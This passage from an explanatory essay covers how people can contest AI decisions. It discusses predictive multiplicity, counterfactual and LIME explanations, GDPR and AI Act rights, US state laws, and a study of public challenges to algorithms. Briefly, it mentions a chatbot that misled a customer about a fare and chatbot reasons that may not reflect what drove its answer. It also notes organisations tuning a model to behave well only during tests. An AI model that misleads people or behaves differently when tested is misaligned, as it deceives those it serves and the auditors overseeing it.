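Predictive multiplicity, the least familiar of these grounds, means that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Suppose the bank trains ten models, and each correctly classifies 80% of past applicants. The models can still be wrong about different people because the bank's staff trained them on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. Six of the models reject the woman's application and four accept it. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) measure this disagreement in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* with a "conflict ratio", the share of models in the smaller group. Hers is 0.4, on a scale from 0 (all the models agree) to 0.5 (an even split).

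Six of the ten models refuse the applicant and four accept her, so at least four are wrong whichever decision is correct. If the bank had picked one of the ten at random, the chance of a wrong decision about her would have been at least 40%. An applicant whom all ten models accept is in a much safer position, even though the bank would quote both applicants the same 80% accuracy.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Four of the ten models would have approved her, but this does not give the refusal a 40% chance of being wrong. The bank has already picked a model, and that model refused her. If refusal is correct, the bank's model made no error, although those four would have. The majority does not prove the bank right either, because the models may share a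 mistake. If the bank has the wrong income on file, all ten could wrongly refuse her.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* treats such a split as a possible reason to reverse the decision unless the bank has good grounds to prefer its own model. A split alone seems too weak a reason for that. If the ten estimates all lie between 78% and 82%, she is a borderline case, and any threshold produces borderline cases. The split is a better argument for a review by someone who can consider new evidence, such as the job contract.

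The result also depends on who trains the models and how. Ten models is a small sample, so even if exactly half of all the models the bank could have trained would accept her, the smaller group would average only about 3.8 instead of five. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested several ways of building the set on artificial data, half of which they made impossible to predict. When they trained every model on the same 8,000 examples, they missed much of the disagreement between models. Resampling the examples revealed far more of it, even with only 200 models, and they found a similar pattern in American census survey data. A bank could therefore train ten nearly identical models and report that they all agree.

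A bank could also object that the set of comparable models is too broad. These experiments counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's. On the survey data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, so a model that was right 68% of the time would have qualified, though few banks would consider the two equally good.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with data on about 17,500 releases. They found that similarly accurate models agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where the models still disagree, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A bank with the same policy would give the woman her loan, but it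 would also lend to more people who default, so somebody has to decide whether the extra defaults are acceptable.

If a person makes the final decision, conflicting scores may matter less, or not at all. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether differences between models affect that person's decision.

### Why common explanations are rarely enough

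Organisations are more likely to offer an explanation than a count of conflicting models. Three common methods work roughly like this:

- **Counterfactual explanations** give a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as €3,000 more income.
- **LIME** makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. Each detail gets a positive or negative weight.
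- **Anchors** are short rules that almost always settle the decision for similar applicants, such as "a long loan and a low bank balance lead to refusal".

An applicant can compare any of these with common sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* illustrates this with decision trees, models that work through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees were trained on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, 700 good risks and 300 bad. One tree rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. For the same applicant, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight (0.0614), which implies that asking for more money makes someone a safer borrower.

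The anchor came from a simpler tree, which refused everyone with a loan longer than 31.5 months and a poor current-account status. This rule covered 83 borrowers in the training data. Ten of them also had good savings, which a reasonable person might think justified a long loan.

The paper proves that such conflicts show only that the model makes an error in some case near the applicant's, which need not be her own. Suppose a bank should lend to people whose chance of repaying is at least 50%, but its faulty model accepts everyone from just above 25% up to 75%. An applicant with a 20% chance is refused, and the counterfactual explanation says she would have got the loan at 26%. She is right that such a small difference should not matter, but her refusal is correct. The mistake is that the bank would lend at 26%.

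The German Credit results are illustrations and do not measure how often explanations help. The tree that preferred larger loans classified only 68% of the borrowers in the test data correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. A model that poor is bound to behave oddly. The paper did not examine how often good models behave oddly, or whether applicants with explanations win more disputes. However, its proofs do not depend on these trees.

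How useful an explanation is also depends on what the applicant needs to achieve. Starting a review takes less evidence than overturning a decision, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* requires only enough to start a review. By that standard, someone who would have got a loan by asking for 38 more has a good case. A counterfactual is stronger still if it changes only something the organisation may not consider. For example, a job applicant who would have got an interview had he been white needs to show little else.

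Most cases are less clear. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It would have helped him to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness caused the result and did not affect his work.

The company could also have told him, truthfully, that with more experience he would have got an interview. Many counterfactuals are true, and an organisation that chooses among them can pick one that does it no harm. Requiring a complete list would be hard, because someone would have to test combinations of features as well as single ones. A model might, for example, treat an applicant worse only because she is both a woman and not white. Counting single features, two such features give three combinations to test, and five give 31.

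A better solution is to let the affected person choose the questions. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) calls this "counterfactual interrogation". In its example, a 58-year-old called Maria scores 0.42 in an automated hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. Under Stewart's proposal, she could appeal and the employer would have to justify the difference, though she would not automatically get the job.

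### What people ask when they can ask anything

All these proposals assume that people want to test models. The earlier interview study *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) let its 24 participants ask whatever they liked. Half of them, mostly jobseekers and their counsellors, considered an algorithm that Austria's employment service had planned to use to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The other half, mainly retired people and care workers, considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall.

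Each participant imagined having a vote on whether to introduce the system, and had two 15-minute periods to question a researcher. For the second period they also received a list of questions collected from AI practitioners. Their questions fell into four categories:

| Category | Questions asked | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | Which features it considers, its errors and limits |
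| System usage | 89 | How people operate it, how it fits into an organisation |
| System context | 69 | Why anyone wants it, who is responsible, what will follow |
| Data | 43 | Where the data come from, whether they are correct and safe |

The totals overstate the interest in technical details, because participants asked many of the questions about specifications and most of those about data only after seeing the list. Without it, they were more likely to ask about purposes and practical use. One jobseeker asked whether there was a right of appeal, and a counsellor asked how anyone could correct the system.

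The answers raised participants' ratings of their own understanding in four cases and lowered them in six. Some of the lower ratings were probably due to participants realising how much they did not know. Nine participants became more confident in their vote. Views of the wristband's risks and benefits hardly changed, while views of the employment algorithm changed a great deal, but in different directions. One counsellor learned that "regional labour market" also stood for where a jobseeker lived, and called it discriminatory. People who thought a system was risky tended to ask why anyone wanted to introduce it, while those who saw little risk tended to ask how it worked.

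The study is small and comes from one region, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since. The participants were also voting on a system, not contesting a decision about themselves. Someone who has just lost a benefit might ask less about the system's purpose and more about her own file. Even so, a conflict ratio or a list of weights would not answer most of the participants' questions about purpose and responsibility. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, criticise most AI explanations as technical, narrow and disconnected from any possibility of change. All three criticisms would apply if the bank told the woman that her conflict ratio was 0.4 but not whom to contact.

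### Wrong inputs, unfair rules and group harms

A wrong input is the easiest problem to solve, but an explanation may not reveal it. The bank may explain the refusal by the woman's debts when the mistake is in its record of her income. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* suggests asking people to confirm their details instead. Before it decides, the bank could send the woman its record of her income, correct the €27,000 and run the model again.

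The home-care case is harder because the answer to the question about relatives is true, so the resident has no error to correct. Her daughter's full-time job is overruling evidence, so the resident has to persuade the council that it matters. The formal account also fits care less well than lending. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, whereas no later event shows how many hours of care the resident needed.

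Even if people with relatives nearby do use less paid care, the resident may object that her daughter should not have to replace a paid carer. Correcting the data or training ten more models would not help her, since every good model might find the same pattern. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* accepts that people can raise such ethical objections but deliberately leaves them aside. To make this objection, she needs to know that the question about relatives is on the form, who put it there and what reason they gave. Schmude and colleagues' participants asked these kinds of questions without prompting.

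Some harms are not visible in any one person's file. Stewart cites the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected applicants over 55. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission showed this by examining results across many applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. A rejected tutor who received a polite email would have had no reason to suspect that her age was the cause. What-if access might have helped her if she had thought to test a different date of birth, but it would not have shown her how many others the software had rejected.

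Proof that a tool shortchanges a group does not settle an individual case, however. If an audit finds that the home-care tool gives residents with working daughters two hours too few on average, some of them may have lost five hours and others none. The resident needs the audit to know what to look for, and her own file to show what happened to her. A charity or regulator can obtain the audit more easily than she can.

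### Decisions by a general-purpose model

The formal account assumes that a model uses a fixed list of features and a fixed threshold. Suppose a bank employee instead gives the woman's bank statements and emails to a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether to lend. The chatbot may recommend refusal one time and approval the next, given the same documents. A single what-if test would then prove little, because the answer might have changed even if the documents had not.

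Repeated tests would be more informative. If the bank runs the original documents 20 times and gets 12 refusals, then corrects her income and gets only 3 in another 20 runs, the error probably mattered. If one decision is correct on the original documents, at least 8 of the first 20 runs were wrong. But there may be no correct decision if the bank never settled which facts should count or how much risk it would accept.

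She would therefore need the employee's instructions, the exact documents and the chatbot's full output. The bank would also have to keep the same version of the model available for testing, as Stewart proposes for automated decisions generally. The chatbot's written reasons are weaker evidence, since they may not reflect what led to the answer. If the bank cannot reproduce the decision, a person should make it again under rules the bank can state. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* questions whether organisations should automate decisions when they can't give people enough information to contest them.

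### Gaming, trade secrets and other people's privacy

Organisations may object that people will use this information to cheat. The risk is smaller for contestation than for recourse, because the woman has to prove that she earns €31,000, and knowing that this figure is high enough does not help her do so. She could still use what she learns in her next application or pass it on to a friend. Stewart proposes limiting each person to 50 tests and estimates that checking for common kinds of discrimination would take 10 to 15. Nobody has tried this limit, and 100 refused applicants working together would have 5,000 tests. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds that people who are already privileged find it easier to adjust to a model's rules, so gaming could increase inequality.

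Organisations could cheat too, for example by making a model behave well only during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties for treating tests differently from real applications.

Trade secrets are a reasonable objection to publishing a model's code, but what-if access reveals only the model's outputs. A competitor could reconstruct the model from enough outputs, which is another reason to limit the number of tests. The objection is weakest for the woman's own data, because telling her what income the bank has on file reveals nothing about its model.

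Other people's privacy is a more serious difficulty. For a woman refused a loan, the most convincing evidence might be the file of a real applicant with almost the same finances who was approved, but showing it to her would expose that person's debts. Letting her test invented cases, such as her own file with one detail changed, avoids this. However, someone who ran many tests could still infer sensitive information about the people whose data was used to build the model. A strict limit on tests protects those people but makes it more likely that she will run out before she finds the error, so the limit should be higher when the decision matters more. A regulator or auditor with a duty of confidentiality can look for patterns across real files on her behalf.

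Fifty tests are also of little use to someone who doesn't know what to try. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realised it was connected to the personality test. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* therefore proposes case workers who know the law, the statistics and the kind of decision involved, and can suggest which tests to run. They would be expensive, and the paper leaves open how much it is reasonable to spend. Some critics would rather have independent institutions approve models in advance, as regulators do with medicines. That might prevent more errors for the same money, but it would not give the woman a way to correct the income in her file.

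## Legal rights to notice, explanation and human review

The woman the bank turned down for a car loan will see the €27,000 in her file only if the bank chooses to show her or the law requires it to. Laws on automated decisions can give people four separate rights: to know that an organisation used AI, to receive reasons, to have a human reconsider the decision, and to obtain a remedy, such as compensation or an order to decide again.

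### Why the home-care resident needs all four

Suppose the council's letter tells the resident only that it used an AI tool to cut her care from fourteen hours to nine. She has grounds for suspicion, but she may guess that the tool misjudged her bad hip and ask her doctor to write about it. If she also has a right to human review, the senior officer reads the doctor's letter, sees that the form already mentions the hip, and confirms the nine hours without anyone having raised the daughter's job.

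If the council had given reasons, the resident would have learned that she lost four hours because her daughter lives nearby, and could have replied that her daughter works full time. If she had no right to reconsideration, though, the council could ignore her reply. Even with a review, she depends on the council to correct itself. If the officer upholds the nine hours because money is short, only a court or another outside body can make the council reconsider.

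A remedy may also compensate the resident for the months without care. But a remedy alone is of little use, because a resident who has never heard of the tool can't tell a court what went wrong.

### The GDPR and decisions made "solely" by machine

The resident already has some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for the first copy. Whether a person or a machine decided the resident's hours, her copy should include the answer about her daughter, but it might not show how much that answer affected the decision.

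Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decisions without waiting for a request. For these decisions at least, the organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

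Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, she can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A council would usually have to rely on national law. It would also have to meet stricter conditions for health data, which a home-care form is bound to contain.

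The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person sign off on the machine's result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked about it, SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

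The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment probably helps the resident. The council's caseworkers must follow a rule that turns each score into a number of hours, so they draw on the score about as strongly as anyone could. The outcome would be less clear if they departed from one score in ten, because the Court set no threshold. A drawback of the test is that a council that gives its caseworkers more discretion may owe residents less explanation, even if most caseworkers still follow the score.

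In February 2025 the Court ruled on what counts as meaningful information, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

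The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For the resident, the council could say that she would have got thirteen hours if no relative had lived nearby. That would be very useful to her, but the council could choose a less revealing comparison, such as the hours she would have got with a worse hip. She could cite the judgment against that choice, because the Court treated the explanation as a means of contesting the decision.

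The Court also limited organisations' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. An organisation that wants to do so must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found such a general exclusion incompatible with the GDPR.

People can enforce these rights themselves. The resident can complain to a data protection authority for free, take the council to court and claim compensation for harm a breach caused her. But the GDPR does not give her a general right to the correct number of hours. If the council explains its decision properly and has a person review it, any dispute she still has is about national social care law.

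### What the AI Act adds

Three articles of the AI Act give rights to people outside the organisations that build and use AI. Two of them concern the systems listed in Annex III, which include those that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential services. Annex III almost certainly covers the home-care tool.

Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system on them. The duty therefore applies even if a caseworker makes the final decision. Separate rules govern law enforcement. According to the Act's recitals, the deployer should also describe the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation, but the article does not require this or set a deadline for the notice.

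The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text, gives a person the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about her and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the deployer took the decision on the basis of a listed system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

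Article 86 does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, and EU or national law can restrict it further. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so a resident who can get an explanation under the GDPR has to use the GDPR. Article 86 gives the resident no right to an explanation from the software company and no right to a review. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26 but not for breaches of Article 86, so any penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national rules.

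Article 86 also excludes systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care, to help coordinators decide whom to move when beds run out. If such a tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device, a patient who is moved cannot use Article 86 to ask why. Hummel and colleagues also observe that the Act regulates developers and deployers but leaves the relationship between users and affected people implicit. The council, for example, has a duty to explain, but the caseworker who visits the resident at home has no duty of her own.

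Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has breached the Act. The daughter, a neighbour or the disability charity could complain. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it does not have to decide the resident's case or restore her hours.

### Is Article 86 usable yet?

The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include notice under Article 26(11).

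The right to an explanation in Article 86 has not been postponed. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The right has therefore formally applied since August, although nobody yet has a duty under the Act to tell people that a high-risk system was involved.

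In practice, people probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027, partly because the right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, but some systems on the list are exempt because they pose little risk, and the test for exemption is also in Article 6.

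The stronger reason is the grace period in Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the date the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show that "operators" includes deployers. Any stand-alone system that scores someone before 2 December 2027 is already in use by then, so its deployer can rely on the grace period. Read literally, the provisions mean that the resident could not oblige anyone to answer under Article 86 before that date. A court might read them differently, but she would be unwise to rely on that.

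She may have to wait even longer because the council already uses the home-care tool, which means the council and the company can still rely on the grace period after December 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. According to the recitals, it also covers later copies of the same model, so another council could buy the unchanged tool in 2028 and have the same extra time.

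This gives the company a reason not to improve the tool. If it leaves the scoring as it is, it doesn't have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2030. But if it changes the scoring so that it no longer counts relatives with full-time jobs as carers, a regulator might treat that as a significant change, and all those duties would apply at once.

### The dispute over the delay

The European Parliament and Council delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national supervision were late. They argue in the recitals that without these, companies would have faced much higher costs and countries might have applied the rules differently. This argument has some merit, since a small company that designs its tests before the standard exists may have to repeat them later, and a complaint is of little use if there is no authority to receive it.

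The argument is much weaker for notice. The council doesn't need a technical standard to add a sentence about the tool to its letters. Lawmakers could have let Article 26(11) begin on time while postponing the technical requirements. They set a separate date for another transparency duty, giving developers whose AI systems were already generating text, images, sound or video before August 2026 only four extra months to start marking the results as artificial. Lawmakers also wrote in the recitals that the amendment as a whole does not reduce protection, which is hard to accept when someone could lose her care in 2027 before the duty to notify her applies.

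Critics who think the Act is too strict also object to the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment is largely cosmetic and only buys time. If she is right, companies will have the same complaints in late 2027, and lawmakers may be tempted to postpone the duties again.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

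The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so people's rights depend largely on the state and the type of decision. California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) covers discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to private and public employers, so in California it could protect the caseworker, but not the resident.

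The act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision. Neither duty applies when the employer relies on the system less heavily, but the act does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review points out. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

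An employer that relied primarily on a system for a decision must say so in writing when it informs the employee of the outcome. The notice must be in plain language and separate from other messages. It must confirm that a human corroborated the system's output, name a contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used.

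These rights are less useful than they sound. Suppose a council's software reports that a caseworker missed twelve visits, when her phone had failed to record them. The reviewer may use the data behind the report to corroborate it, and so could check it against the same faulty log and find that it matches. The reviewer may also look at other evidence, such as witness interviews, but doesn't have to ask the caseworker. By the time the caseworker learns about the software, the council has already decided to dismiss her. The act gives her no right to correct the log or to have anyone reconsider the decision.

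The act gives these rights to "employees", so an independent contractor, such as a self-employed courier, would first have to show that she is really an employee. According to another National Law Review article, the act carves out gig workers, but the final text does not mention them. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, self-employed people also get most of the rights to explanation and review.

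Employees also have little power to enforce the act. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Employees can probably sue for penalties on the state's behalf under a separate law, the Private Attorneys General Act, but according to the same article, they cannot claim lost wages or compensation for distress. A union can also waive the act in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement states the waiver explicitly and itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

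The California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 947*, describes the bill as a narrower version of SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems for a much wider range of decisions, such as pay and work assignments, and to tell job applicants about systems used in hiring. It also covered independent contractors. Newsom objected that its notice requirements were unfocused and would apply to even the most innocuous tools. His objection is reasonable for a firm that uses simple scheduling software, but advance notice would have let the caseworker question the visit log before she lost her job over it.

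Legislators narrowed SB 947 further before it passed. An earlier version would have let workers sue over violations that harmed them (California Legislature, *SB 947*). The version the state Senate approved would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The final act forbids only certain uses, such as predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it. Industry groups and local governments had opposed the bill, which the state's union federation sponsored.

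### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado's SB 26-189 would be more useful to the resident. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that businesses had criticised for its broad duties to manage risks and assess impacts, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

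According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers must give clear notice when a person interacts with a covered system. If the decision goes against her, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. She can ask for the personal data the system used, have factual mistakes corrected, and request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration.

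As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) let deployers give the initial notice through a prominent public posting, such as a link. Someone like the resident, who had her assessment at home, might never see it. She couldn't correct the answer about her daughter, because it is true, and the right to correction does not extend to predictions or scores, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Her best chance would be human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, may not simply default to the output, and must consider relevant evidence, which could include the daughter's job.

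However, deployers only have to offer this review as far as is "commercially reasonable". That is an odd test for home care, and an organisation that refuses many people could use it as an excuse not to offer reviews. The deployer also appoints the reviewer, so the review is not an independent appeal. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must first give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. People can still sue for discrimination under older laws.

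Connecticut's act, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, is strongest on notice. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employees and job applicants, and the notice duties begin on 1 October 2027. According to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, an employer must give written notice before making a decision in which a system's output is a substantial factor. The notice must name the system and state its purpose, the categories and sources of personal data, and how the system will assess that data. An employer that withholds a trade secret must say so and give the legal basis.

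A rejected applicant would therefore know more in advance than a dismissed employee in California. But the rules Proskauer describes give applicants no right to reasons afterwards, to correction or to human review. The attorney general enforces the notice duties, and individuals cannot sue over them. The act does help people who bring discrimination complaints under existing law, because since 1 October 2026 an employer cannot defend itself by saying it relied on a system.

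### Family, neighbours and groups

Nearly all these rights belong to the person the decision is about. The daughter loses her mornings because of the council's decision, but she is not "subject to" it, so she cannot use Article 86 or Article 22 in her own name. She may have a small right under Article 15, because if the file identifies her as the relative nearby, that is her personal data too and she can ask for a copy. The copy would show her that the council counts her as a carer, but would not entitle her to a review. She can also act on her mother's behalf, but only if her mother is willing and well enough to authorise it.

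A neighbour who starts checking on the resident at night has even fewer rights. She probably does not appear in the file, and her main option under these laws is to file an Article 85 complaint. In the American states, the rights to notice and review likewise belong to the employee, applicant or consumer whom the organisation is assessing.

Groups also have difficulty challenging a tool, because none of these rights entitles a resident to figures for everyone it has assessed. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations represent people who authorise them, and some EU countries let them act without authorisation. The AI Act also lets approved consumer organisations bring collective cases against traders, but a council that rations care may not count as a trader. A duty to carry out impact assessments, like the one Colorado has just dropped, is one of the few that would make an organisation look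 for patterns across a group before anyone complains.

### The entitlements by law

| Entitlement | Law | Who holds it | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | Now | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Notice | AI Act, Article 26(11) | People about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | From 2 December 2027; by 2 August 2030 for older public-sector systems | Market surveillance authorities |
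| Notice | California SB 947 | Employees whom an employer disciplines or dismisses primarily on a system's output | From 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Notice | Colorado SB 26-189 | People facing important decisions that a system materially influences | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Notice | Connecticut's 2026 act | Employees and job applicants | From 1 October 2027 | Attorney general |
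| Reasons | GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone, for their own data; people subject to solely automated decisions, for the logic | Now | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Reasons | AI Act, Article 86 | The person subject to the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026; probably unusable before 2 December 2027, and later for older systems | Depends on national rules |
| Reasons | California SB 947 | The same employees, but only a description of their own data | From 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
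| Reasons | Colorado SB 26-189 | People who receive an adverse decision | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Human review | GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | Now | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Human review | California SB 947 | The same employees, before the decision and without a right to be heard | From 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
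| Human review | Colorado SB 26-189 | People who receive an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Remedy | GDPR | People whose data rights an organisation has breached; they can seek orders and compensation | Now | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Remedy | AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach; they can only complain | Since 2 August 2026, though most high-risk duties do not yet apply | Market surveillance authorities |
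| Remedy | California SB 947 | Employees, mostly through the state | From 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors and probably employees suing for penalties |
| Remedy | Colorado and Connecticut | No new individual right to sue | Not applicable | Attorney general |

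## What happens when people challenge AI systems, and what helps them

Many of these rights are too new for anyone to know how well they work, but people have been challenging AI systems without them for more than a decade. Pi and colleagues analysed 43 of these disputes to see who brings a challenge, how organisations respond and what changes afterwards.

### How Pi and colleagues chose and sorted their cases

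The researchers looked for cases in two earlier academic collections, in news reports and in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. They searched the database for words like "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit" and got 296 results. After removing duplicates across all sources, they had 87 candidates. They dropped those that made no concrete demand, such as manifestos and general arguments online, and stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything from new ones, which left 43. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The three disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and discussed these until they agreed.

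The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional organisations, and regulators. Regulators usually have more power than the others, but Pi and colleagues count a regulator as a challenger when it struggles to enforce the law against a company.

People challenged five things. In the home-care example, the daughter could object to the nine hours (a decision), the question about relatives (the design), rationing care by score at all (the application) or the council's failure to tell residents about the tool (institutional practice). People also challenged infrastructure, such as a new data centre. Disputes often begin with one bad decision and widen as people find out what caused it.

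The possible outcomes were relief for individuals, changes to the system, wider changes in policy or practice, and little or no change. A case could have more than one. Organisations abandoned the system or the disputed feature in 16 of the cases in the table and paid compensation in six.

Pi and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented cases, most of which had reached the news or a court, so the 37% figure is not the share of all challenges that get rid of the system. A resident who wrote two letters to the council and gave up would not be included, and there may be thousands like her for every lawsuit. The study also has no comparison group, so it can suggest why some challenges succeed but cannot show that any particular factor caused the success.

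### How organisations push back

Pi and colleagues found six kinds of response. The last column of this table goes a little beyond their own recommendations.

| Response | Example | What challengers need |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer about a fare, was a separate legal entity | Someone who can trace who built, bought and used the system |
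| Deny or play down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people got more home care under a new algorithm, though nearly half lost a lot | Records from many people |
| Restrict challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to finish its internal appeals before going to court | A lawyer |
| Defend the algorithm | The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | An independent expert |
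| Withhold information | Confidentiality agreements stopped officials in a Missouri town from telling residents about a planned data centre | A right to see documents |
| Make small concessions or delay | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse staff, and meanwhile kept up the practice | Someone to check what happens after a victory |

Some of these responses are reasonable. A company may really not be responsible, and an algorithm may be better than what it replaced. But challengers have to spend time and money answering bad arguments as well as good ones. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer, but he first had to bring a case over one air fare.

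Five factors seemed to affect the outcome: whether people could trace a concrete harm to somebody, whether they formed a visible coalition, whether the organisation had an easy alternative, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed the problem. In December 2020, the algorithm at Stanford's hospital system left most junior doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccines. Several of these factors favoured the doctors, who protested, and within days Stanford went back to having people decide.

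Pi and colleagues add that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, and that clear evidence of harm matters most at the start while enforcement matters most after a win. This is plausible, but they identified the factors in cases whose outcomes they already knew, so it is best treated as a hypothesis that the following cases can help test.

### Fourteen years in Idaho

Idaho pays for services that let about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. An assessor records each person's needs once a year, and software turns the answers into a maximum budget. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made similar adjustments for the rest of the form.

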